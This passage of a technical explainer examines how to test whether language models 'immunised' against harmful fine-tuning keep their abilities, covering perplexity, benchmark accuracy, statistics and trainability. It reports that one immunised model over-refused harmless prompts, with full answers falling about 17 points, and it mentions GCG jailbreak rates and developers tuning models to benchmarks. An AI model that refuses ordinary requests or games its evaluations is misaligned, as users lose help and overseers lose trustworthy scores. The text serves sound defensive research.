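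To compare two models on the same text, it is enough to subtract their losses:

perplexity of immunised model / perplexity of base model = exp(*L*_immunised − *L*_base)

A ratio of 1 means no change. If perplexity may rise by at most 10%, the average loss may rise by at most about 0.095 nats, whatever its starting value.

### Why the choice of text matters

WikiText is a common choice because it is public, clean and familiar to researchers. But it consists of encyclopaedia articles, with little of the code, conversation or informal writing that people expect a chatbot to handle. The 2024 demonstration used RedPajama instead because it resembles the model's pre-training data.

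A third option is a mixture. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses 10,000 English sentences sampled from sources including books, Wikipedia and other web pages. The researchers found that perplexity tracked other test scores about as well with a smaller sample, and they did some of their screening with only 50 sentences. But they were looking for severe damage, and 50 sentences are probably too few to enforce a 10% limit.

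The *PreUnlearn* results suggest that the subject of the reference text matters as much as its source. All the passages came from Wikipedia, yet perplexity rose far more on subjects close to the forgotten material. A developer who immunises a model against biological weapons should therefore include ordinary biology in the reference text, since legitimate users could lose the most there. An average over all of Wikipedia would understate that loss.

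Perplexities are not comparable if they were measured in different ways, for example with different tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens. Suppose two models give a sentence the same overall probability, for a total loss of 24 nats. If the first model's tokeniser splits the sentence into eight tokens, the average loss per token is 3 nats and the perplexity is about 20. If the second's splits it into 12, the average is 2 nats and the perplexity is about 7.4. The second model looks much better, although both predicted the sentence equally well.

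The context length matters too, because a model can usually predict a token better when it sees more of the preceding text. Some corpora are also more predictable than others. The demonstration's perplexity of 48 isn't directly comparable with the values below 10 that newer, smaller models reach on WikiText-2, because the texts and tokenisers differ, and probably the context lengths do too.

Even the choice of passages within one corpus can affect perplexity. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) reports that the unmodified Qwen3-4B had a perplexity of 7.35 on 40 windows of WikiText-2 and 7.90 on the full test set. The difference is about 7%, which is most of a 10% allowance. After the researchers reduced the precision of the model's calculations, the figures rose to 11.0 and 11.8. Both are about 1.5 times the original, so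 the choice of passages has almost no effect on the ratio. Immunisation doesn't normally change the tokeniser, which makes this ratio easy to calculate and more useful than the immunised model's perplexity alone.

### What perplexity detects

Perplexity is a good way to detect damage that affects most of a model's output. Yang and colleagues studied model editing, which changes a model's weights to replace a single fact. One edit about Elon Musk's acquisition of Twitter left GPT-J, an older language model, unable to write coherent text. The researchers applied many such edits, each to a fresh copy of GPT-J, and picked out the 30 copies with the highest perplexity. All 30 did much worse than the original on tests of common sense and text completion.

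They then created 23 damaged versions of each of three models. Most had perplexities between the original value and 1,000, but three had much higher perplexities, up to about 50,000. Versions with higher perplexity generally did worse on the tests, so for this purpose perplexity could replace a full set of benchmarks.

Researchers who edit models often test locality, meaning whether unrelated facts have survived. In two cases, perplexity was a better guide than this narrower check to whether the model still worked. One edit to GPT-2-XL passed the locality test but raised perplexity to 6,275, and the model answered only 55% of questions correctly on a common-sense test where guessing gives 50%. Another edit failed the locality test, but perplexity was 68 and accuracy 71%.

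Immunisation can fail in the same way, especially if the loss includes a term that can keep growing, so a perplexity check is worth running. But a correlation across perplexities from normal values to 50,000 is little help in interpreting a difference between 8.0 and 8.5. Yang and colleagues recommend perplexity for detecting drastic changes, not for precise comparisons between models.

### What an average can hide

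Suppose immunisation leaves 99% of a model's token predictions unchanged but raises the loss on each of the remaining 1% by 2 nats. The average loss rises by 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 nats, which multiplies perplexity by exp(0.02), an increase of about 2%. But in each affected prediction, the correct token becomes about 7.4 times less likely, so its probability might fall from 0.74 to 0.10.

In a sentence about where and when a scientist was born, most tokens follow from grammar and familiar phrasing. The town and the year may be only a few tokens, but they are what someone asking would want to know. If the damaged 1% consists of tokens like these, the model will still write fluently but often get facts wrong. A limit of 10% would let nearly 5% of all tokens become this much harder to predict.

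Perplexity would not change at all if the loss on the other 99% of tokens fell by about 0.02 nats each. A retain term could have this effect if its data resembled the reference text, because the model would get slightly better at predicting the common patterns in that text while losing rarer facts.

Perplexity also doesn't test how well a model writes. During the measurement, the model is always given the correct preceding text, even if it predicted the last token badly. When it answers a question, it has to continue from its own output, so one mistake can lead to another. Some unlearning methods cause models to repeat tokens until the answer becomes incoherent, so *Unlearning That Lasts* measures repetition in answers to 1,000 instructions. It also uses a language model as a judge to compare the answers with those of the original model.

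*Prune, Don't Merge* (2026), a study of compressed models, includes closer comparisons with the base model. One is cross-perplexity, the base model's perplexity on the compressed model's answers, which is high when the base model gives those answers low probability. This could miss a model stuck in a loop, because repeated text is easy to predict. Another compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, whereas ordinary perplexity uses only the probability of the token that actually came next. The study also counts how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and many did even where the overall score hardly changed.

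### How closely perplexity tracks other abilities

The best recent evidence on mild damage comes from quantisation, which makes models cheaper to run by storing numbers with fewer bits. Sathyanarayanan and Xu quantised the activations of four models to four bits and compared perplexity on WikiText-2 with scores on three question-answering tests. TriviaQA and NQ-Open ask factual questions that the model must answer from memory. CoQA gives the model a short passage that contains the answer. The changes below are relative to the unquantised model and are calculated from the paper's scores for a well-tuned version of each quantised model.

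| Model | Rise in perplexity | Fall in TriviaQA | Fall in NQ-Open | Fall in CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 6% | 14% | 11% | 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7% | 10% | 15% | 3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10% | 13% | 23% | 1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16% | 17% | 22% | 4% |

The first three models would pass a 10% limit on perplexity, although each lost at least a tenth of its factual accuracy. Their ability to find an answer in a passage hardly changed. A user who mostly summarises documents might not notice the damage, but someone who relies on the model to recall facts would.

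Quantisation was also more likely to remove correct answers that few other models could give, as the arithmetic above would suggest. For each model, Sathyanarayanan and Xu sorted the questions by how many of the other three unquantised models could answer them. In three of the four models, quantisation removed 43 to 51% of the correct answers to questions that no other model could answer, but only 6 to 9% of those to questions that all the others could answer. The fourth, Qwen3-1.7B, showed a similar but weaker pattern. Rare facts appear in few texts, so forgetting them has little effect on average loss.

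Two models with almost the same perplexity can differ greatly in how many factual questions they answer correctly. The researchers replaced the quantisation error in Llama-3.2-3B with random noise of equal overall strength. Perplexity was 8.84 with the quantisation error and 8.94 with the noise. Of 777 factual questions that the original model had answered correctly, the quantised model got 227 wrong and the noisy model got 506 wrong.

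In *PreUnlearn*, the mismatch went the other way. Su and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions from their Wikipedia passages and tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after gradient ascent:

| Passages | Perplexity, compared with base | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be forgotten | 4.97 times | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same subject | 3.49 times | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Different subjects | 2.31 times | 59.0% | 56.2% |

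On unrelated subjects, perplexity more than doubled, yet accuracy fell by only about three percentage points. In the quantisation study, much smaller rises in perplexity came with larger falls in accuracy, so a given rise in perplexity does not correspond to a fixed loss of accuracy. The difference between the studies is partly due to their tests, since recalling a name is harder than recognising it in a list. Gradient ascent may also have made the model worse at predicting the wording of the articles without removing as many of the facts. Su and colleagues tested only one model and one algorithm in this way, and they don't claim that the result validates perplexity for unlearning in general.

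Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, explains why perplexity can be a poor guide to accuracy. On a multiple-choice question, accuracy depends on whether the model ranks the correct answer above the others. If compression makes every answer half as likely, perplexity rises but the ranking stays the same, whereas changing only the order of two close answers lowers accuracy and barely affects perplexity. In Xu's experiments with compressed models, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy ranged from 0.77 on a test of choosing plausible endings to 0.20 on a set of yes-or-no questions.

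Perplexity can be used more modestly to rank methods by how much damage they do. In the quantisation study, for 33 of 34 pairs of settings applied to the same model, the setting with the higher perplexity also lost more factual accuracy. The ranking became less reliable when quantisation systematically deleted small values, so that the errors no longer resembled random noise.

The ranking also fails for some skills. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compared several ways of compressing models used for financial tasks. Ranking the compressed models by WikiText perplexity gave the correct order for classification, but not for questions requiring numerical answers. The quantisation method GPTQ had better perplexity than AWQ, another quantisation method, but did worse on all the numerical tasks. After pruning with Wanda, the model kept much of its ability to classify but lost most of its ability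 to answer numerical questions, and a single perplexity value can't represent that difference.

Pruning produced the most extreme mismatch between perplexity and performance. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, LLM-KICK, on which every pruning method made models significantly worse at knowledge-heavy tasks after removing only 25 to 30% of the weights, although perplexity hardly rose. Models pruned in a fixed pattern lost more than 97% of their accuracy on one set of factual questions while their perplexity remained reasonable.

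None of these studies tested immunised models. Unlearning is probably a closer comparison than quantisation because it targets particular content, as immunisation does, whereas quantisation affects the whole network. If so, the greatest danger is damage to harmless knowledge closely related to the harmful content, which measuring perplexity on a general reference text would mostly miss.

### How immunisation papers use perplexity

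*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* describes perplexity on a dataset such as WikiText as "a more indirect proxy of how the language model will behave" and recommends standard capability benchmarks instead. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, while users care about what it writes in response to their requests. The two are related, since the model uses the same probabilities for both, but the strength of that relationship has to be established for each kind of task.

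A network can also change internally without changing its predictions on ordinary text, as in the 2024 demonstration, where the reference loss stayed steady. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) makes a similar point about compressed models, comparing changes to their internal features at matched levels of perplexity.

Later immunisation papers give perplexity a smaller role. The SpecDef paper reports it alongside benchmark scores when testing the released model, and counts an attack run as having ruined the model if perplexity doubles. A doubling would be far too lenient as a limit for stability, because it allows the average loss to rise by 0.69 nats, about seven times as much as a 10% limit does. For Representation Noising, Rosati and colleagues judged stability mainly by accuracy on standard benchmarks.

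## Zero-shot accuracy as a test of stability

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends testing stability with standard benchmarks such as MMLU. Researchers usually report zero-shot accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly with no worked examples in the prompt and no training on the task. They compare the base and immunised models' scores on the same questions. However, the standard scoring method doesn't require the model to write a sentence, and average scores can't show whether a drop of one or two points is due to chance, slight damage everywhere or serious damage in one subject.

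### How a harness scores a question

An evaluation harness is a program that puts benchmark questions to a model in a fixed format and calculates the scores. The most relevant here is the Language Model Evaluation Harness from the research group EleutherAI. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, by its developers Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), explains why so many benchmarks are multiple-choice. People can word a correct answer in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are language models themselves. With a fixed list of options, a simple program can mark the answer.

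The harness does not wait for the model to write its choice. For each question, it goes through these steps:

1. It adds one of the answer options to the end of the question.
2. It records the probability the model gives to each token of that option, given everything before it.
3. It adds up the logarithms of these probabilities to get the option's log-likelihood.
4. It repeats this for the other options and picks the one with the highest total.

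The question scores 1 if that option is correct and 0 if it is not. Accuracy is the average over all questions.

The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so every extra token tends to lower the total, which favours short options. To correct for this, the harness can divide each total by the length of the option before choosing. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such tests, notes that the harness generally reports both versions, as "acc" without the correction and "acc_norm" with it. The correction can change the answer, as in this invented example about which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis:

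| Option | Characters | Log-likelihood | Log-likelihood per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| oxygen | 6 | −3.0 | −0.50 |
| carbon dioxide | 14 | −4.2 | −0.30 |
| helium | 6 | −5.4 | −0.90 |
| water vapour | 12 | −7.2 | −0.60 |

The model's answer is oxygen under acc, which is wrong, and carbon dioxide under acc_norm, which is right. A third method subtracts the option's log-likelihood without the question, so that an option doesn't score higher just because it is a common phrase. A stability test can use any of these methods, provided it uses the same one for both models.

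### Prompt formats and worked examples

The example above uses the cloze format, in which the model sees only the question and the harness scores the full text of each option. The prompt can instead list the options with letters, and the harness then scores only the letters. These answers are typically a single character, as *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, points out, so length correction makes little difference.

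The question format can affect a model's score more than its knowledge does. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. It scored 72.4% in the cloze format and 26.5% when answering with letters, which is close to chance. The researchers concluded from its answers that it was failing to follow the lettered format. On the harder ARC questions, Mistral-7B did better with letters, scoring 72.4% compared with 50.1% in the cloze format.

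Immunisation could therefore damage a model's ability to answer with letters while leaving its knowledge intact, and a test that used only the letter format would make this look like forgetting. Testing in both formats would help to distinguish this damage from a real loss of knowledge.

Papers also measure capability with few-shot prompts, which include some solved questions. *TamperBench* uses them for MMLU-Pro. *Representation Noising* describes the harness as supporting both zero-shot and few-shot testing, but doesn't give the number of examples alongside its stability results. Scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even on the same benchmark.

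Worked examples can help a model understand the task, but they can also cause errors. In *TamperBench*, a Llama model trained with the CTRL defence kept repeating the answer from one example. It did no better without examples, scoring 0.08, so the examples were not the only problem.

Zero-shot prompting may not be the most sensitive choice either. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) looked for the test settings that best tracked the progress of 26 small models during pre-training. Testing with five worked examples and several prompt wordings was consistently informative. The study did not include damaged models, but a setting that detects small improvements may also detect small losses well.

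### What the usual benchmarks can reveal

Four benchmarks appear often in stability tests:

| Benchmark | Approximate size | Task | Damage it can reveal | Damage it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,000 questions | Exam questions in 57 subjects | Widespread loss of academic knowledge | Serious loss in a few subjects |
| HellaSwag | 10,000 questions | Choosing the most plausible ending for a short description | Loss of common sense or basic language ability | Loss of specialist knowledge |
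| ARC-Easy | 2,400 questions | School science questions | Loss of elementary science | Loss of advanced science |
| TruthfulQA | 800 questions | Questions that invite a popular misconception | A shift towards popular falsehoods | Loss of general ability |

TruthfulQA is the hardest to interpret as a measure of damage. A model that loses knowledge of a subject may also lose the misconceptions about it, so its score may not fall. HellaSwag is the most similar to perplexity, because both depend on how well the model predicts ordinary text. None of the four benchmarks measures whether the model can write a long answer, hold a conversation or follow detailed instructions.

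### The stability results for Representation Noising

Rosati and colleagues used these four benchmarks because they were prominent on a public leaderboard of open models. They added WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out which of two things a sentence refers to, and two tests related to harm. Ethics asks for moral judgements about everyday situations, and CrowS-Pairs compares sentences that differ in whether they express a stereotype. The models are Llama-2-7b-chat before and after immunisation:

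| Test | Base model | Immunised model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.38 | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| MMLU | 0.46 | 0.45 | −0.01 |
| HellaSwag | 0.58 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| WinoGrande | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.74 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Ethics | 0.59 | 0.60 | +0.01 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.64 | 0.63 | −0.01 |

The paper concludes that Representation Noising does not degrade capability. The results rule out a general collapse, which is an achievement for a method that fills part of a model's internal representations with noise. But four of the five capability scores fell and none rose, so a small loss is also plausible.

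The fall on CrowS-Pairs from 0.64 to 0.63 is probably a slight improvement. The harness normally reports how often the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in each pair, so 0.5 would mean no overall preference. Biderman and colleagues doubt that such artificial pairs show how a model will behave in realistic use, so neither score is strong evidence about bias.

### How large a difference has to be

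A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone might ask, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* questions, it is:

standard error = √[*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*]

At 60% accuracy on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) = 0.0155, or about 1.5 percentage points. If researchers test two models with accuracy near 60% on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 2.2 points. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 4.3 points here.

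Stability tests can do much better because both models answer the same questions. Most questions are easy or hard for both, and this shared variation cancels out when researchers compare the answers one by one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons generally, since they make a test more powerful without any extra data. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula:

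paired standard error = √(variance of the score differences / *n*)

When each answer is either right or wrong, the calculation uses only the number of answers that changed. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the immunised model gets 60 wrong that the base model got right, and 40 right that the base model got wrong. The net loss is 20 questions, or 2 points. The standard error is approximately √(60 + 40) / 1,000 = 0.01, or 1 point. The loss is therefore about two standard errors, which is the conventional threshold for statistical significance. If the comparison had ignored the pairing, the loss would have looked like noise.

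The accuracy scores also differ by only 2 points, although 100 answers changed. If 260 answers had become wrong and 240 right, the net loss would still be 2 points, but the standard error would rise to about 2.2. The loss would no longer be significant, even though half of the model's answers would have switched between right and wrong. The number of changed answers is therefore worth reporting alongside the net loss.

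The results for Representation Noising include no standard errors or counts of changed answers, but we can estimate what values would make a drop significant. The 2-point fall on ARC-Easy corresponds to about 48 of its roughly 2,400 questions. In a test that ignores the pairing, a drop would have to exceed about 2.5 points to be significant. In a paired test, this drop would be significant if fewer than about 600 answers changed between right and wrong. That seems likely for two models with such similar scores, so the small loss was probably real. However, the published scores are rounded, and the true fall could be anywhere between 1 and 3 points. A 1-point fall would be significant only if fewer than about 150 answers changed.

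A non-significant difference doesn't prove stability either. In the example with 100 changed answers, the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 0 to 4 points, so a developer who can accept a loss of up to 3 points can't yet claim that the model meets that standard. If a tenth of answers change, narrowing the interval to one point on either side of the estimate takes about 3,800 questions. It would be better to set the acceptable loss before the test, as with the harm threshold φ, and then check that the whole interval falls within that limit.

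These calculations assume that the questions are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns that they are not independent in reading tests with several questions about each passage, so the ordinary standard error is too small. In the extreme case, 1,000 questions about 200 passages would provide only as much information as 200 independent questions. At 60% accuracy, the standard error would be 3.5 points instead of 1.5. The paper solves this by calculating the error from whole groups of related questions.

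The standard error, which the harness estimates by default, also excludes variation between immunisation runs. It shows only how much the score might change with other questions. Representation Noising is very sensitive to the random seed, but its stability table gives only one score per test. Repeating immunisation with several seeds would show whether the runs that resist attacks well also preserve the model's capabilities.

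### Checks of safety before an attack

Rosati and colleagues reported little overall change in safety before an attack. They found no significant change on a suite of bias tests, using 100 prompts from each benchmark. They also tried to jailbreak the model with 64 harmful requests. The success rate of GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply, fell from 11% to 5%. That is a difference of about four requests, which is not statistically significant in such a small sample. Three simpler attacks failed against both models.

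The clearest change was on XSTest, which contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as a request for the definition of a bomb, together with requests that are actually unsafe. GPT-4 classified the answers:

| Prompts | Model | Refused | Partly refused | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Base | 7.95% | 3.97% | 88.08% |
| Safe | Immunised | 11.28% | 17.29% | 71.43% |
| Unsafe | Base | 86.49% | 5.41% | 8.11% |
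| Unsafe | Immunised | 81.82% | 13.64% | 4.55% |

The share of safe prompts that received a full answer fell by almost 17 points. The paper describes a small but significant increase in refusals of these prompts, but only outright refusals rose so slightly. Some partial refusals may still be useful, since they can contain the requested information along with an ethical warning. Even so, the drop in full answers is much larger than any change in the stability table, and a user who asks about medicines or computer security could well notice it.

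The exact size is uncertain because the paper reports using 250 safe prompts, but its percentages do not correspond to whole numbers out of 250. They fit totals of 151 answers from the base model and 133 from the immunised one, which suggests the count omits many answers. If the omitted answers were unusual, the comparison could be misleading.

### Scores that have little room to fall

Guessing on four-option questions gets about 25% right. A model that scores 27% before immunisation could therefore lose everything it knew about the subject and drop by only 2 points. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 24.5% on MMLU in the lettered format, so that test would be useless for measuring damage to its knowledge.

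One way to account for guessing is to rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. For a score *y* and a guessing score *b*, Qian and colleagues give the formula (*y* − *b*) / (1 − *b*), with negative results set to zero. On MMLU, the immunised Llama model's score falls from 0.28 to 0.27 on this scale. The 1-point loss in raw accuracy is about 5% of the base model's accuracy above guessing, which is still small but larger than the raw figure suggests. Rescaling doesn't help if the base model was already guessing, so it is better to choose tests on which the base model does reasonably well.

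Probabilities can show damage before accuracy does, because the correct option can become less likely and still rank first. Qian and colleagues compared accuracy with conditional probability, which is the correct option's share of the total probability across all the options, and answer probability, which is the probability of the correct option by itself. They found answer probability more informative for small models, while accuracy became more competitive as models grew.

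### When a model can choose an answer but not write one

Scoring the options restricts the model to a list of possible answers, as *In Case You Missed It* (2024) explains. This avoids having to extract an answer from a long response, but the model also gets credit for answers it might never give.

Suppose a damaged model responds to a question with the meaningless word "assistant" with a probability of 0.90, the correct letter, B, with 0.04, and each of the other three letters with 0.02. The harness compares only the letters, so it picks B and marks the question correct. The conditional probability of B is 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.40, which doesn't look alarming either. Only the answer probability of 0.04 shows that a user would almost never see the correct answer.

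The CTRL model in *TamperBench* shows that such output is a realistic concern. Without worked examples in the prompt, it sometimes repeated the word "assistant" or the list of options. About 20% of its answers contained phrases from the instructions given to an earlier model for rewriting the training data. *TamperBench* requires models to write their answers, so these failures lowered the score. Biderman and colleagues also cite evidence that option scoring and written answers give different results on multiple-choice questions.

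A stability test should therefore include tasks that require writing. One such task can be fairly informative about others. In *TamperBench*, when tampering reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79 to 89% of cases. But in the remaining 11 to 21%, the other score did not fall that much, and the figures don't show how often an ability declined while MMLU-Pro accuracy held steady.

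Scoring written answers can also make damage look worse than it is. The TAR model, for example, lost marks for leaving out the letters of its answers. For the other models in *TamperBench*, though, the program that extracts the letters agreed with a language-model grader 98.4% of the time. The program is usually adequate, but someone should read a sample of the answers, especially after a large fall in accuracy.

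### Losses in subjects close to the harm

Harmless knowledge closely related to the harmful material is probably at the greatest risk, and average accuracy over many subjects can almost completely hide its loss.

Suppose a developer immunises a model against biological weapons, and 500 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions test closely related biology. If accuracy on those questions falls by 20 points, the model gets 100 more of them wrong, but its overall score falls by only about 0.7 points. The 1-point fall for Representation Noising could therefore reflect either a slight loss everywhere or a serious loss in a few subjects. The stability table doesn't report subjects separately, so it can't show which happened.

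Results for individual subjects have larger errors because each has far fewer questions. With 100 questions and ten changed answers, the paired standard error is about 3.2 points. A researcher who checks all 57 MMLU subjects should also expect about three significant differences by chance. It is safer to decide before the test which subjects are closest to the harm, combine their questions, and compare accuracy on them with accuracy on a group of unrelated subjects. If MMLU has too few relevant questions, the developer will need to find or write more.

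An MMLU score also depends on how it is averaged. The official score gives every question equal weight, but some researchers average within each subject first and then across subjects. Biderman and colleagues report that this can change the result by several percentage points, which is more than the losses that stability tests are meant to detect.

### Tuning a model to a short list of tests

Developers who know which benchmarks will appear in the stability table can protect those scores in particular. They might include similar questions in the harmless data used during immunisation, or try many settings and keep the one with the best results. Even if they don't intend to mislead, choosing the best result favours settings that scored well on those questions by chance.

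Biderman and colleagues describe a related problem with the Open LLM Leaderboard. People fine-tuned models to match details of the test format, such as the characters that separate parts of the prompt, so their scores could rise without any improvement in the abilities the tests were supposed to measure. There is no evidence that Rosati and colleagues did anything similar, but they did search over many settings for Representation Noising, which makes a separate final test more important.

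One solution is to choose the settings using one group of benchmarks and report stability on a separate group. The second group could include tasks in unfamiliar formats, since the settings are less likely to be accidentally tuned to these. Publishing the evaluation code and the individual answers would also let others repeat the comparison and run the paired tests.

### When accuracy and perplexity disagree

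As Xu explained for compressed models, perplexity and accuracy can change independently. In the next example, immunisation affects two questions differently. Each option is a single token, and the numbers are invented.

| | Correct option: before → after | Best wrong option: before → after | Rise in loss on the correct option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.45 → 0.43 | 0.43 → 0.45 | 0.05 nats | Right → wrong |
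| Question 2 | 0.80 → 0.40 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.69 nats | Right → right |

The model now gets the first question wrong after a tiny change in probability, but it still gets the second right even though the correct answer has become half as likely.

If accuracy falls while perplexity stays steady, the model may have lost rare facts, much as the quantised models did. Alternatively, many answer options may have been nearly tied, and small changes reversed their order. In that case, about as many answers should change from wrong to right as from right to wrong, whereas lost knowledge should produce mostly new errors. The model may also have become worse at using the prompt format, which testing with a second format would help to reveal.

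If perplexity rises while accuracy stays steady, the model may have become less confident without changing its ranking of the answers. Su and colleagues' unlearning results came close to this pattern. The cause could be fairly harmless. For instance, immunisation that trains a model on refusals might shift its predictions towards conversational text and make it worse at predicting encyclopaedia articles. But the pattern could also mean that the model still recognises correct answers but no longer writes them reliably. To help distinguish these cases, evaluators can examine answer probabilities and samples of the model's writing, and check whether accuracy was already too close to guessing to fall.

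## Trainability: can the immunised model still learn harmless tasks?

Perplexity and benchmark accuracy describe a model as its developer released it. They can't show how it will respond to further training, which is the reason many people download an open model. The trainability condition in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* compares how well and how quickly the two models learn a harmless dataset, *D*_ok:

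best *u*(immunised model after *t*₁ steps, *D*_ok) ≈ best *u*(base model after *t*₂ steps, *D*_ok), with |*t*₁ − *t*₂| ≤ ε

Here *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the numbers of steps the two models need to reach their best scores, and ε is the largest difference the defender accepts. The paper's condition uses a minimum, which suits a loss, but for a capability score the best value is the highest.

Suppose the two models learn a task like this (the numbers are invented):

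| Training steps | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 260 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Immunised model | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The base model reaches 0.82 after 200 steps and the immunised model after 260. The immunised model takes 60 steps longer, so it fails if ε is 20. A researcher who compared the models only at step 260 would see identical scores and miss the delay.

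Because the formula uses the absolute difference, a model that learned the task faster, in 140 steps, would also fail, which can't be the intention. A percentage would also be more useful than a fixed ε, since 60 extra steps add 30% to a job of 200 steps but only 0.6% to one of 10,000. Learning curves flatten towards the end, so which step has the best score depends partly on chance. It is more reliable to count the steps each model needs to reach, say, 95% of the base model's best score.

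Trainability is the optional condition, since a model that can't learn anything new is also safe from harmful fine-tuning. But losing it gives harmless users a reason to develop tools for undoing the defence, and attackers could use those tools too. How much trainability a defender can give up depends on how people will use the model. A developer who releases weights mainly so that others can run the model might accept poor trainability, but a company with a fine-tuning service could not, because its customers pay to train the model.

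### Tasks with room to learn

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends testing trainability on tasks that the model does badly before training and much better afterwards. Otherwise, a high score can reflect ability the model already had. If training raises a base model's score on a task from 0.80 to 0.83, an immunised model that learned nothing would still score 0.80 and seem only slightly worse. If training raises the base model's score from 0.20 to 0.83, the immunised model would still score 0.20, making its failure to learn obvious.

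The paper suggests GEM, a collection of text-generation tasks, because some of them can require a model to turn ordinary sentences into structured data, which few models do well without training. Rosati and colleagues followed this suggestion when they tested Representation Noising. They trained the base and immunised versions of Llama-2-7b-chat on five GEM datasets for one epoch each and measured ROUGE-1, the word overlap with the correct output.

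| Dataset | Base, before | Base, after | Immunised, before | Immunised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViGGO | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| E2E NLG | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| DART | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| CACAPO | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Conversational Weather | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The final scores never differ by more than 0.01. This is a clear improvement on the 2024 demonstration, in which the immunised model failed to learn ViGGO at all. The learning rate was 8 × 10⁻⁵, the same as in the strongest attack of the main comparison. ViGGO has about 5,100 training examples, so one epoch takes roughly 640 steps at the reported batch size of 8. By comparison, 1,250 steps of harmful training at the same learning rate left the harm score at 0.12. Representation Noising therefore did not simply make the weights untrainable.

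The results provide less evidence about speed. Both models trained for the same number of steps, but there are no scores from partway through, so a delay like the one in the invented example would not show. Rosati and colleagues also used only one learning rate here, although a defence could make harmless training fail at some rates and not others. ROUGE-1 counts matching words regardless of their order, so a model could score well after putting the right values under the wrong labels. The scores on Conversational Weather are low for both models, so they are weaker evidence than the scores on the other four pairs.

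### Curvature and the speed of learning

Representation Noising is meant to remove information about harmful text. Other methods are designed to change how fast a model learns, which depends on the shape of the loss. For example, a loss with two weights might form a long valley that is steep across (curvature 100) and nearly flat along its length (curvature 1). With a learning rate above 2/100, each step across the valley would overshoot by more than the last, so the steep direction limits the rate. At a rate of 1/100, a single step removes the error across the valley, but each step removes only 1% of the remaining error along it.

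The condition number κ is the ratio of the two curvatures, here 100. A real model has one direction for every weight, and a matrix of second derivatives called the Hessian contains all the curvatures. Its largest and smallest singular values, σ_max and σ_min, give the steepest and flattest curvatures, so κ = σ_max / σ_min.

For a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, a standard result limits how far the weights can still be from their best values after *t* steps:

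squared distance after *t* steps ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^*t* × squared distance at the start

At κ = 10, the factor is 0.9 per step, and the limit falls to a hundredth of its starting value after about 44 steps. At κ = 1,000, the factor is 0.999, and the same reduction takes about 4,600 steps. This suggests that a method could meet both the resistance and trainability conditions by giving harmful tasks a large κ and harmless tasks a small one.

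### One set of features, two condition numbers

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, worked out when this is possible. In their setting, a released network turns each input into a list of features, and the attacker keeps those features fixed and trains only a final linear layer. If the network that produces the features is also linear, with weights θ, and the loss is the squared error, the Hessian is:

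*H* = θᵀ*K*θ

The matrix *K* describes how the input data vary in different directions. Harmful and harmless data have different matrices *K* but share θ, so the defender looks for a θ that makes κ large for the harmful data and small for the harmless data.

An invented example shows how this can work. Suppose the inputs have two components. The harmful data vary with strength 4 in the first and 1 in the second, and the harmless data vary with strength 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so both tasks start with κ = 4. If θ doubles the first component, the strength of its variation quadruples. The harmful task then has strengths of 16 and 1, so its κ rises to 16, while the harmless task has strengths of 4 and 4, so its κ falls to 1. If both datasets had started with strengths of 4 and 1, the same change would have raised κ to 16 for both tasks.

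Zheng and colleagues prove the general version of this limit. If the two datasets vary in the same directions, with the same order of strength, no θ can both make the harmful task as hard as possible and make the harmless task as easy as possible. The theorem concerns linear models, but it supports the worry that an immunised model may struggle most with harmless tasks that resemble the harmful one.

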